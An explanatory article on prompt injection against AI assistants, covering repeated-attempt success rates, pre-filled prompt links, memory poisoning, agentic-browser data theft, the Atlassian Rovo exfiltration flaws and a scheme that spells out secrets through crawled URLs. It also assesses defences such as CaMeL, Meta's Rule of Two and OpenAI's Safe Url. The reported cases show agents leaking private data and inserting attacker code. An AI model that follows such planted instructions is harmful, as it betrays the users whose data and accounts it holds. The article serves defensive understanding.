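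Real attempts are not independent, and measurements suggest the formula can be too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

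This is probably because a model is much weaker in some situations than in others. In the contest, people made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios. Once an attacker has succeeded in the weak scenarios, more attempts add little. Still, a model that stops more than 95% of single attacks but fails in most scenarios after a hundred attempts is not safe against an attacker who keeps trying.

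The developers reply that each successful attack now takes more effort. Contestants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who had to send Marta 200 emails would give her email provider many chances to notice the attack.

But an attacker with access to the same assistant can test attacks on their own account, then send Marta only the one that works. At least half of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on succeeded again. A tested attack can therefore have a far higher chance of success than the average across all attempts, including the failures that led to it.

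OpenAI demonstrated this on an AI agent that managed a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation of the agent, then attacked the real one. It achieved all three goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, and few criminals could afford to train an equivalent. But if automated tools like it become cheaper, needing 200 attempts will no longer be much of an obstacle.

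### Whether a capable model resists deception better than a person

OpenAI expects that "a maximally intelligent AI model" will resist social engineering better than a human agent, but says such a model won't always be feasible or affordable to use. A more capable model might detect that a request makes no sense for the task, or that an email's sender is unlikely to have the authority they claim.

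So far, a model's general ability has been a weak guide to its resistance. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate in the contest with its score on a test of difficult science questions. Attacks succeeded slightly less often on models with higher scores, but the correlation was only −0.31, and one that strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The researchers think a developer's training methods matter more.

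Comparisons within a single company's models support OpenAI's view better. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted more attacks than the smaller Sonnet 4.5, which resisted more than the still smaller Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's recent models are less consistent. Sol did better than Luna in the GPT-6 generation but worse in the GPT-5.6 generation.

None of these tests gave people and models the same attacks. At UC San Diego Health, about 10% of employees clicked in a typical phishing simulation, a higher rate than most of the 2026 figures for a single attack on a model. But those emails came from a fixed set, and nobody had tested them on the employees and revised them hundreds of times. The employees also differed, so an email that fooled one usually failed on the next, whereas an assistant's users all share the same model.

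## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Even GPT-6 Sol, which resists about 97% of OpenAI's indirect injections, will sometimes follow one. Some security specialists therefore assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and try to limit the harm it could then do. They rely on deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model in the same way whatever anyone has told the model. A familiar example is a cash machine's daily withdrawal limit, which applies whatever reason a customer gives for needing more.

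### Why the database fix does not carry over

David C argues for this approach by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when few database-backed websites had protection against it. After a decade of data leaks, better defaults made it rare.

A parameterised query protects the database by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text. The database receives a command with a gap in it, such as an order to find the guest whose name is "?", and works out the command's structure before filling the gap. If the visitor's text contains an order to delete the guest list, the database only searches for a guest with that text as a name.

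David C points out that a language model never settles the structure first in this way, because it reads everything as one sequence of tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) adds that software can use SQL's grammar to tell a command from a value, but ordinary language has no such grammar. "Forward this to accounts" is an instruction when Marta types it, but only part of the text when it appears in a letter she wants summarised.

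This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", one that nobody can fix the way Hardy could fix his compiler. He therefore advises developers who connect a model to tools to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If they can't accept that risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may reveal the attack.

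David C says only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, which is a judgement about current models and not a proof. Recent models fail less often, but that doesn't contradict him. No developer claims that a model stops every prompt injection attack, including those nobody has invented yet, as a parameterised query does for SQL injection.

### The refund limit

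OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion through an analogy with customer service. A worker who can issue refunds and gift cards hears from customers who falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and sometimes from customers who make threats. The worker's employer sets rules but expects some of these customers to succeed anyway. Its computer system therefore flags emails that look like phishing and caps the refunds a customer can receive, which limits how much a worker who believes a false story can refund.

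OpenAI has good reason to expect that attacks will sometimes mislead its models. Outside researchers sent OpenAI an example of a malicious email from 2025 that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring. It contained instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". When a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about new employees, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows about fail because the model refuses, and it has added checks for the rest, such as one that looks for conversation data being sent out in a web address.

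OpenAI suggests that developers ask what limits a human would have in the same job, and build those. This is easy for refunds, because a company can decide how much it is willing to lose. Information is harder to limit. A cap of five emails a day would not help Marta much, because a single email containing a sign-in code could let an attacker into her bank account. The comparison with staff is also imperfect, because AI agents are "still open to attacks that human users wouldn't fall for", according to David Kohlbrenner, a computer scientist quoted by the University of Washington.

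A more useful parallel is the access employers give staff for particular purposes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an AI agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent may take there. Marta's assistant can read every message in her mailbox and write to anyone, but it needs neither permission to summarise a page about fire safety.

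### Dangerous combinations

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The stranger who wrote the fire-safety page isn't allowed to open Marta's mailbox, so once the assistant has read the page, it isn't either. Even if the hidden paragraph misleads the assistant into trying to fetch the message from her bank, the attempt will fail.

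The rule would also prevent much of what Marta wants from an assistant. The assistant couldn't read a guest's email about a booking and then check her private calendar, because the guest doesn't have access to that calendar. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the person who proposed the idea acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

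Willison also warns of a narrower danger, data theft, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent is vulnerable when it has three things at once: private data, content that an attacker might have written, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. EchoLeak, for example, needed Copilot to have access to company documents, read an outsider's email and load an image from the web. Willison lists more than a dozen products with the same weakness, and says their makers usually responded by blocking the route for sending data out. Marta's email connector provides all three capabilities by itself, since anyone can write to her.

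Willison adds that companies can't protect people who combine tools from different suppliers, so those people have to avoid dangerous combinations themselves. This is user education, but like the advice to connect few services, it works even if Marta never notices an attack. She does have to understand that tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

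- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

Property C is broader than Willison's version because it also includes actions such as deleting a file or paying a deposit. If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs supervision from a person or some other reliable check.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant. Without property A, it reads only messages from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real mail. Without C, it writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft. Only having a person check each draft would suit Marta, since most of her guests are strangers when they first write.

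Designers can limit other agents in different ways. In Meta's examples, a research agent fills in forms all over the web, but in a browser with no signed-in accounts. A travel agent knows the customer's personal details and reads the web, so it must ask before booking and may not visit web addresses it has constructed itself, because those could leak the customer's data. An agent's limits can also change partway through a task. It might research a question online, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal files.

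When an assistant has memory, a new session may begin with a note that a malicious page planted in an earlier one. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat stored memory as untrusted, along with web pages and email.

Meta presents its rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect injections, and admits that some popular uses will not fit it easily. Meta's own Muse assistant has all three properties once a user lets it read and control a mailbox, so under the rule it should not act without supervision.

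### CaMeL, step by step

Software can track each piece of data and control where it goes, instead of taking a capability away from the whole assistant. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described CaMeL, a research system that does this. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first defence he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees.

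Suppose Marta tells her assistant to send the fire inspector the safety report, and says that the inspector's address is in her notes from Tuesday's meeting. Other people can edit those notes. A planning model receives Marta's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program:

```
notes   = find_file("Tuesday meeting notes")
address = ask_isolated_model("Find the inspector's email address", notes)
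report  = find_file("fire safety report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the notes but does not show them to the planning model.
2. It passes them to a second model, which can read text and return an email address but has no tools.
3. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from notes that other people can edit, so the interpreter labels it untrusted too.
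4. Before sending the email, it checks a policy, such as a rule that attachments may go only to approved addresses. If the inspector's address is on Marta's list, the interpreter sends the report. Otherwise it blocks the email or asks her.

Suppose someone has added an instruction to the notes telling AI assistants to forward Marta's bank messages. The isolated model may be completely fooled, but it can't open her mailbox, and the program has no step that opens it. The planning model could have written such a step, but it never saw the notes.

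The attacker can still get the isolated model to return a false address for the inspector. Willison, who proposed the two-model design in 2023, credits the CaMeL paper with pointing out this flaw. The labels and the policy check are meant to address it.

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, with instructions planted in the data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

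The score depends heavily on the planning model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists CaMeL's original results for two other models. CaMeL completed 74.3% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and 1.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Security was much more consistent, with one successful attack in 1,926 trials.

People building rival systems have since found CaMeL less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their own test, which may explain part of the difference.

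Much of the loss seems to come from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each with two models. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. Adding the checks lowered this to 37.5% for both models, but also reduced successful attacks from 5 of 622 to none of 588.

Those figures may lead developers to underestimate the policies. Separating the two models stops most of the benchmark's attacks because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that the plan would never include. But real attackers can choose their targets. If a developer left the policies off and attackers knew that nothing checked the address, they would concentrate on changing it.

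Narisetty and colleagues also warn that nearly all the scores for these systems come from fixed sets of attacks. The early scores for hardened models did too, and those scores later collapsed. They tried a tailored attack on Progent, a system that checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This result is only mildly reassuring because the test was small and used one weak model and one style of attack.

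### Six ways to build a narrower assistant

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on today's kind of language model. It describes six patterns, which developers can combine, for building useful agents that could offer such guarantees. The guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm.

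| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developer did not foresee, and any use of the results | To trigger an unwanted action from the list, if they can influence the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Changing course because of what it reads | To alter the details of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
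| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not divide into separate documents | To get their own document wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while an isolated model reads untrusted text | Plans that depend on what the text says | To corrupt the isolated model's answer |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps the model can't predict | To alter the data that passes through the program |
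| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt once it has turned it into a query | Details of the prompt that could have improved the answer | To influence the query |

These losses are easy to accept in some products. An online shop's chatbot may need only to find an order or direct a customer to the password settings, so it loses little by using the action selector. A developer can use map-reduce to find this month's invoices among a company's files. Instructions in a malicious file could get that file marked as an invoice, but they couldn't make the assistant send any other file.

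An email assistant is a harder case. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to work for most requests, because a stranger's email should rarely determine what the assistant does next. But an attacker can exploit some requests even when the plan is sound. Suppose Marta asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan must include searching her mailbox and replying to the sender. A hidden instruction in the email could make the assistant look up something private and encode it in the reply using invisible characters, so Marta could read the draft carefully and still approve it.

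### Agents that use a browser

Policies are easier to write for a tool called "send email" than for a mouse click. An agent that uses a browser or a desktop clicks on points on the screen, and the same click might close an advertisement or confirm a payment.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this kind of agent, without CaMeL's data policies. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to anticipate what might appear and write instructions for each possibility. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks.

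The researchers report that their system keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure counts a task as complete if any of five attempts works. Without the protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 automatically graded tasks. With it, the agent completed 62 of these in five attempts and only 31 in a single attempt. A user who couldn't tell which attempt had worked would get much less than 57% of the original performance.

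The system also has a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A plan will often include a step for closing a website's cookie notice. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like such a notice, and when the agent clicks on it, still following its plan exactly, the browser opens the attacker's site. Choosing among the plan's own branches gives an attacker far less power than giving new orders would, but neither of the two extra checks the researchers tried was reliable against such attacks.

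Browsers already have a strong defence called the same-origin policy. If Marta has her bank's website and an unfamiliar one open, the policy stops the unfamiliar site from reading or changing the bank's page. It also separates a page from embedded material from another site, such as an advertisement.

An agent that sees everything Marta sees can carry data across that barrier. Suppose she asks it to summarise a page that shows her guests' bookings. An advertisement on the page contains a self-submitting form and hidden instructions to copy the summary into it. The browser won't let the advertisement read the bookings, but the agent reads them and types them into the form.

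Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February. Four gave the agent the access and abilities that this attack needs: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. In these four, the barrier between websites is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection, because a website that can't get past the browser's own rule may be able to use the agent to get around it.

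The researchers completed the theft only on Atlas. The other three agents refused simple instructions planted in a page, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner were not trying to write sophisticated ones. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, in which a language model keeps rewriting the planted text to get an agent to move data between sites.

Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings, while OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. This response misses the point if a barrier is meant to contain a model that has already been fooled, since the researchers were testing what would happen after an injection worked.

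The remaining browsers were safer because their agents could do less. The agents in Firefox, Brave and Edge could not type into a page. That protects Marta from a self-submitting form no matter how easily the model is misled, but it also means the agent can't fill in a form for her. Firefox also sends the model only the text of the main page, in a standard request that the user can read. Edge's agent, however, could read several open tabs without asking.

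Some companies partly restrict which websites their agents can use. Google's "Agent Origin Sets" limit Chrome's agent to websites related to its task, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not establish how Google decides which sites are related, or whether a malicious page could influence the decision. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents.

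Limits on permissions also matter. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes attacks in which a user asks a browser agent only to read something, but text on the page gets it to approve a request for account access on another site. Marta would probably never see the request. The paper cites an experiment that tested the same agent action with broad permissions and with permissions that covered only the task, and found that the permissions determined whether the action went through.

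For now, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend avoiding agentic browsers altogether. In their summary for users, they are a little milder and advise caution, especially with Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code inside web pages.

### What the limits cost and what they miss

Critics usually complain that these designs make assistants less useful. Some of this loss is unavoidable. If Marta asks her assistant to pay the bill in a file, the payment details have to come from the file, so a rule against using untrusted data in payments will block the task.

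But the loss depends on the design. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planning model can approve such a use of untrusted data before reading any. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice what CaMeL scored with its policies on. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested another set of controls by inserting the attacker's command directly, as if the attack had already misled the model. Those controls lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points.

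Somebody also has to write the policies. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still struggles with the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service, so he is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to define security rules. Marta would depend on her assistant's default settings, and a default that lets her write to new guests all day might be far too loose for a lawyer. Progent can get a language model to write its rules, but then part of the protection depends on a model again. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers also have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program without seeing any of that output.

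The labels can also be wrong, because CaMeL trusts whatever arrives as the user's request. Its planning model would write a program to carry out the text of a pre-filled prompt link or a prompt that Marta had pasted from a website, so these attacks need a different remedy.

Garby and colleagues found subtler errors in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program changes a value only if a bank balance is low. An unchanged value then reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL marks the value as secret only when the program changes it, so the program can still email the unchanged value. An attacker can't write the program, so the fault is hard to exploit, but a defence that people adopt for its guarantees has to get such details right.

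Finally, an assistant can do harm without breaking any rule. If a web page leads it to recommend a dishonest supplier, for example, no data leaves Marta's mailbox, so no policy applies. Meta says its Rule of Two does not cover false information in an agent's answers.

Both successful attacks on the agent that Garby and colleagues built were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, but the attacker had replaced its contents with a different payment request. The agent read the right file and made the kind of payment the user wanted. The researchers note that three other systems, including CaMeL, had trouble with similar cases, and they regard this as a limit of any defence based on where data comes from. Stopping the payment depends on the model or the user noticing that the bill looks wrong.

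## Closing the link and memory channels

Pre-filled prompt links work because the application presents a stranger's text as the user's own. A programmer can correct that even if the model remains just as easy to fool. David C's argument that language models are inherently confusable therefore doesn't mean that every attack on an AI assistant exploits one flaw that nobody can fix.

Websites had a very similar fault long before AI assistants existed, and web developers know how to fix it.

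### Cross-site request forgery

Marta's browser normally sends the cookie that keeps her signed in with each request to her bank. Cross-site request forgery, or CSRF, exploits this. In an example from MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a guide for web developers, an attacker builds a page with a hidden bank transfer form, already filled in with the recipient and amount. A script submits the form when the page loads. If Marta opens the page while she is signed in, her browser may send her cookie with the form. The bank then finds a valid cookie and transfers the money.

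*Cross-Site Request Forgery*, written as background for a feature of the Go programming language, classifies this as a confused deputy attack. The browser has Marta's authority, and a stranger's page can use that authority.

The classic fix is a token, a long random number that the bank puts in its own transfer form. The bank accepts a transfer only if it includes the right number. The attacker can't guess the number, so the forged form fails.

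A newer fix relies on the browser, which adds a header called Sec-Fetch-Site to each request. Its value is "cross-site" if another website started the request, "same-origin" if the bank's own page did, and "none" if the user started it directly, for example from a bookmark. All the major browsers have supported this since 2023. The bank can then refuse transfers that other sites start. Neither fix requires anyone to judge whether a transfer looks suspicious.

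Pre-filled prompt links work much like the forged form. Someone else's page or email sends a signed-in browser to the assistant with a prompt in the address, and the assistant acts on the prompt with the user's authority. The application can tell which prompts arrived this way because it receives typed text through the input box but has to extract a link's text from the address before the model can read it. A rule can therefore depend on where a prompt came from, regardless of its wording.

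The standard CSRF protection isn't enough by itself, though. It blocks forged transfers but allows ordinary requests to open a page, including links to an assistant, because opening a page shouldn't change anything. MDN warns developers not to let such requests carry out actions, which is what happens when an assistant starts searching a mailbox as soon as a page opens. Banks also have an easier choice because they rarely need to accept transfers from other websites, whereas a news site's summary button works only if the assistant accepts requests from other websites.

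OpenAI used the newer defence for ChatGPT. The security company Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that ChatGPT submitted a prompt contained in a link as soon as the page opened. One test prompt told ChatGPT to save to its memory an instruction to answer only "yes" from then on. Tenable reported the problem to OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI released a fix to everyone on 30 April, but a week later Tenable found that the attack still worked. In July OpenAI said it had added protections against automatic submission, based on the Sec-Fetch-Site header. Fixing this ordinary fault apparently took three months, but the fix did not depend on the model recognising an attack.

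In October 2025 another security company, LayerX, reported a CSRF flaw in ChatGPT. If a signed-in user followed a link to a malicious page, the page could send a forged request that wrote instructions into ChatGPT's memory. In LayerX's demonstration, the planted text later led ChatGPT to add code from the attacker's server to a program the user had asked for. The memory belonged to the account, so the instructions applied on every device where the user signed in. LayerX withheld the technical details, but by its account the request wrote to the memory directly, so training the model to distrust web pages would not have stopped it.

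### What to do with a prompt from a link

The smallest change is to put the link's text in the input box and wait for the user to press Enter. This adds one keypress for the user, and publishers can keep their buttons.

Claude's website already worked this way, but Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes how researchers hid instructions in the link using invisible formatting tags. The user saw a harmless prompt in the box, but the model also received the hidden part. Anthropic has fixed this. According to Oasis Security's *PromptFiction*, Claude's desktop application submitted a link's prompt immediately, and if the prompt was long, the chat window showed only the opening lines. The researchers began theirs with a request for a picture made of text characters and put the harmful instructions further down. Anthropic changed the application to fill the box and wait for the user to send the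 prompt.

Letting a link fill the prompt box but not send the prompt helps only if users read the prompt and understand what it would do. Microsoft found polite requests to remember a company behind "Summarise with AI" buttons, and many people would willingly send those.

The application can also label the text, perhaps with a line above the box reading "This came from a link. You did not write it." Such a label takes little work to add. Atlassian's Rovo had no such label, or any other warning that a link had started the session, when Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) examined it. The application can pass the label to the model as well, but Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style influences models more than its label does. The label is more useful to ordinary software, which can use it to set the assistant's permissions for that chat.

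That would allow a third change, in which the assistant runs the link's prompt in a restricted chat with no connectors, no stored memories or past conversations, and no permission to save new memories. A news site's button would still work, since summarising a public article needs none of these. A link for finding last month's invoices in the user's mailbox would stop working. If Marta pressed Enter without reading the prompt, the attacker still couldn't get anything from her mailbox.

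The restriction has to cover more than connectors, because the Oasis researchers got Claude to upload a user's earlier conversations to an attacker's account without using any. It also has to last as long as the link's text stays in the chat. In another demonstration, the researchers told Claude to draw its picture and do nothing else for the moment, but to add a "remote debugging" feature to any program it wrote later. The user then asked for a program and approved saving the file, as most people would, and the file contained code that connected to the attacker's computer.

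A link could still make a restricted chat give a bad answer, such as praise for a dishonest supplier. Restricting the chat still looks like the best trade-off among these changes, because it keeps the use that publishers mainly want and protects people who don't read the prompt. The published accounts of the fixes to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Rovo do not mention such a restriction.

The strongest change is to stop accepting prompts in links. This closes the route, but it also breaks publishers' buttons and the shortcuts and other programs that Oasis Security gives as the legitimate reason for the feature. Attackers could still ask people to copy and paste a prompt, though presumably fewer people would do that than click a button. In February 2026 Microsoft listed the link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, so none of their makers had removed the feature by then.

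### Two flaws in Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an AI assistant that can search a company's Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. In August 2026, security researchers published two ways to steal data from it. Both used the same route: Rovo put the company's data in a web address on the attacker's server and then opened that address.

RovoBlast used a link with a pre-filled prompt. *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, by a researcher using the name loacker, describes a prompt that asked for help identifying a bird in a picture. To see the picture, Rovo had to put the user's email address into the picture's web address. The same trick extracted a private key, a kind of password for software, from a Confluence page. Varonis found that one click was usually enough, without the repeated requests Reprompt had needed.

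loacker reported the flaw on 4 November 2025, and Atlassian fixed it on its own servers on 8 July 2026. The links no longer "inject and auto-execute" an attacker's instructions. That wording doesn't make clear whether a link can still fill the box.

The other attack, which PromptArmor reported to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, used instructions hidden in a guide to organising tasks. A user uploaded the guide and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo suggested sensible changes but also sent the tickets' contents and Confluence documents to the attacker. PromptArmor reports that this worked even when the company had turned off web search, because that setting did not disable Rovo's tool for opening web addresses.

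PromptArmor described the flaw as unresolved when it published on 5 August. The Hacker News found no update three days later and could not tell whether the July fix had affected the document route. A search of coverage up to late August found no announcement of a fix.

Atlassian could close the link route by refusing to run text from a link's address. It can't stop Rovo from reading documents, because customers want Rovo to read them. The dates are weaker evidence of that difference than they seem, because Atlassian took eight months to fix the link flaw, while PromptArmor published its finding after about two and a half months.

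The document attack also relied on an ordinary software fault. PromptArmor points out that nothing stopped Rovo from opening an address it had just put together. A check before it opened the address could have blocked both thefts, even with the model completely fooled.

### Checking an address before opening it

OpenAI has built such a check, called Safe Url. In early 2023, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that ChatGPT could leak data through web addresses. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, OpenAI showed little interest at first and added an early check that December.

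Tenable later got past that version. The check always approved addresses at bing.com, and Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that redirect to other websites. An attacker whose site appeared in Bing could therefore use an approved address to reach it.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) advises against relying on a list of trusted sites, partly because of redirects and partly because a strict list produces frequent false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings. OpenAI instead checks the exact address against those recorded by its crawler, a program that explores the public web without access to users' conversations. If the crawler has already recorded the address, ChatGPT may open it automatically.

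Suppose a hidden instruction tells ChatGPT to open collector.example/?code=482913, where the number is a sign-in code from Marta's mailbox. The crawler has almost certainly never seen that address, because nobody could have published it before the code existed. ChatGPT then has to try another site or show Marta a warning, which OpenAI says can include the information the link would send. The check doesn't need to recognise the instruction as an attack or the number as a secret.

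An attacker can still leak information by choosing among addresses that the crawler has recorded. Rehberger described this method in 2023, and he reports that OpenAI acknowledges it in its technical paper. The attacker publishes 36 ordinary pages, one for each letter and digit, and waits for the crawler to record them. The attacker then uses the hidden instruction to direct the assistant to open the pages in the order that spells out the secret.

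With *N* pages, each request can convey one of *N* values, so a secret with *M* possible values needs at least

log *M* / log *N*

requests, rounded up. A six-digit code has a million possible values. It takes six requests with ten pages, or two with a thousand. An email of 2,000 characters would take about 2,000 requests with one page per character, which is slow and conspicuous. So the check is much better at protecting long documents than short codes, and short codes are often what an attacker most wants.

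Rehberger suggests that the assistant not open the same address twice in a session, or that it keep a copy of each page for a few minutes. Either would make it harder to spell out a secret that contains repeated characters.

Small differences in the rule can also matter. Willison describes a tool, web_fetch, that refused addresses the model had constructed but accepted any link on a page it had already fetched. An attacker could set up a site that generated a series of links and ask visiting assistants to reveal their user's name by following them. OpenAI's rule should block newly generated pages, because its crawler has not recorded them. But as Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also accepts any address in the user's own message. If the text of a pre-filled link counts as the user's message, an attacker can get ChatGPT to accept addresses by listing them in the link.

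The check also has to be in place wherever data can leave. ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps lacked the early version, and Rehberger worries that developers of new features will forget to use the current one. Some routes bypass the check. PromptArmor found that when an assistant replies through a messaging app such as Telegram, the app may open any link in the reply to show a preview, which sends the data out without the assistant opening anything. An assistant that can send email can leak data without using a web address at all.

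Outside evidence on how well ChatGPT's protections work is limited but encouraging. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested attacks that ask an assistant to send a secret to an outsider. The attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time when the researchers used OpenAI's model through its developer API, but failed in all 48 valid trials in ChatGPT. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so they don't credit Safe Url or any other safeguard. With only 48 trials, the attacks' true success rate in ChatGPT could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

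### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting that turns off most of the ways ChatGPT can send data out. Users have to turn it on themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to get it in June.

In this mode ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests to other websites. This also defeats the trick of spelling out a secret with 36 pages, because the attacker's server never learns which ones ChatGPT read. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists other features the setting disables, including deep research, agent mode and file downloads. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access to connected services, and changes made through them, when these conflict with its protections. Willison (2026)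 wrote in *OpenAI Help* that the setting looks "really good to me".

It would probably remove Marta's reason for connecting an assistant to her email. OpenAI doesn't recommend it for everyone, and said in February that most users don't need it. She can turn it off for a single chat, but then it doesn't protect her in the chat where she is using the riskier features.

Organisations have more choice because their administrators decide which connected services stay available. OpenAI advises administrators to consider whether an outsider could see the effect of each action. Writing a note in a private file is safer than commenting on a public page because an outsider is less likely to see it.

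Lockdown Mode does not stop an injected instruction from distorting an answer, and OpenAI does not guarantee that it will prevent every leak. It does not cover network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, or change how memory works. A malicious file could therefore plant an instruction in memory during a locked-down chat, and that instruction could take effect weeks later in a chat where Marta has turned Lockdown Mode off.

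### Controlling what enters memory

An assistant's maker can protect memory more directly by controlling what gets stored. The simplest measure is to record where each entry came from and when. The false instruction about Marta's accountant would then appear in her settings with the address of the fire-safety page beside it, and she would be much more likely to spot it. If the company later learned that the page was malicious, it could delete every entry from that page for all users at once.

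The record doesn't prevent the entry from doing harm in the meantime. The application also has to create the record itself, because a fooled model could give a false source. A forged request like LayerX's might look as though the user had made the change, so the memory also needs ordinary CSRF protection.

A stronger measure is to stop web pages, emails and link prompts from writing to memory at all. This is hard because text moves between parts of an assistant. ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and Tenable says this model had no access to the user's memories. But Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that a web page could get SearchGPT to include instructions for ChatGPT in its answer. ChatGPT followed those instructions when it read the answer, which let the researchers plant and steal memories.

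So the ban has to cover anything derived from a stranger's text, including a summary of it. Software can enforce this by tracking where text came from, as CaMeL does, or by blocking all memory writes once a chat contains outside material. The second method is simple, but Marta uses her assistant mostly for emails and web pages, so the assistant would save very little about her. She would have to enter her preferences in the settings by hand.

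Expiry is a milder option. The application could delete entries that came from outside material if the user has not confirmed them within, say, a month. This limits how long a forgotten click can influence the assistant, but it would not have saved Marta's guest list, which went to the attacker after three weeks. A shorter limit would protect her better but delete more of the entries she wants.

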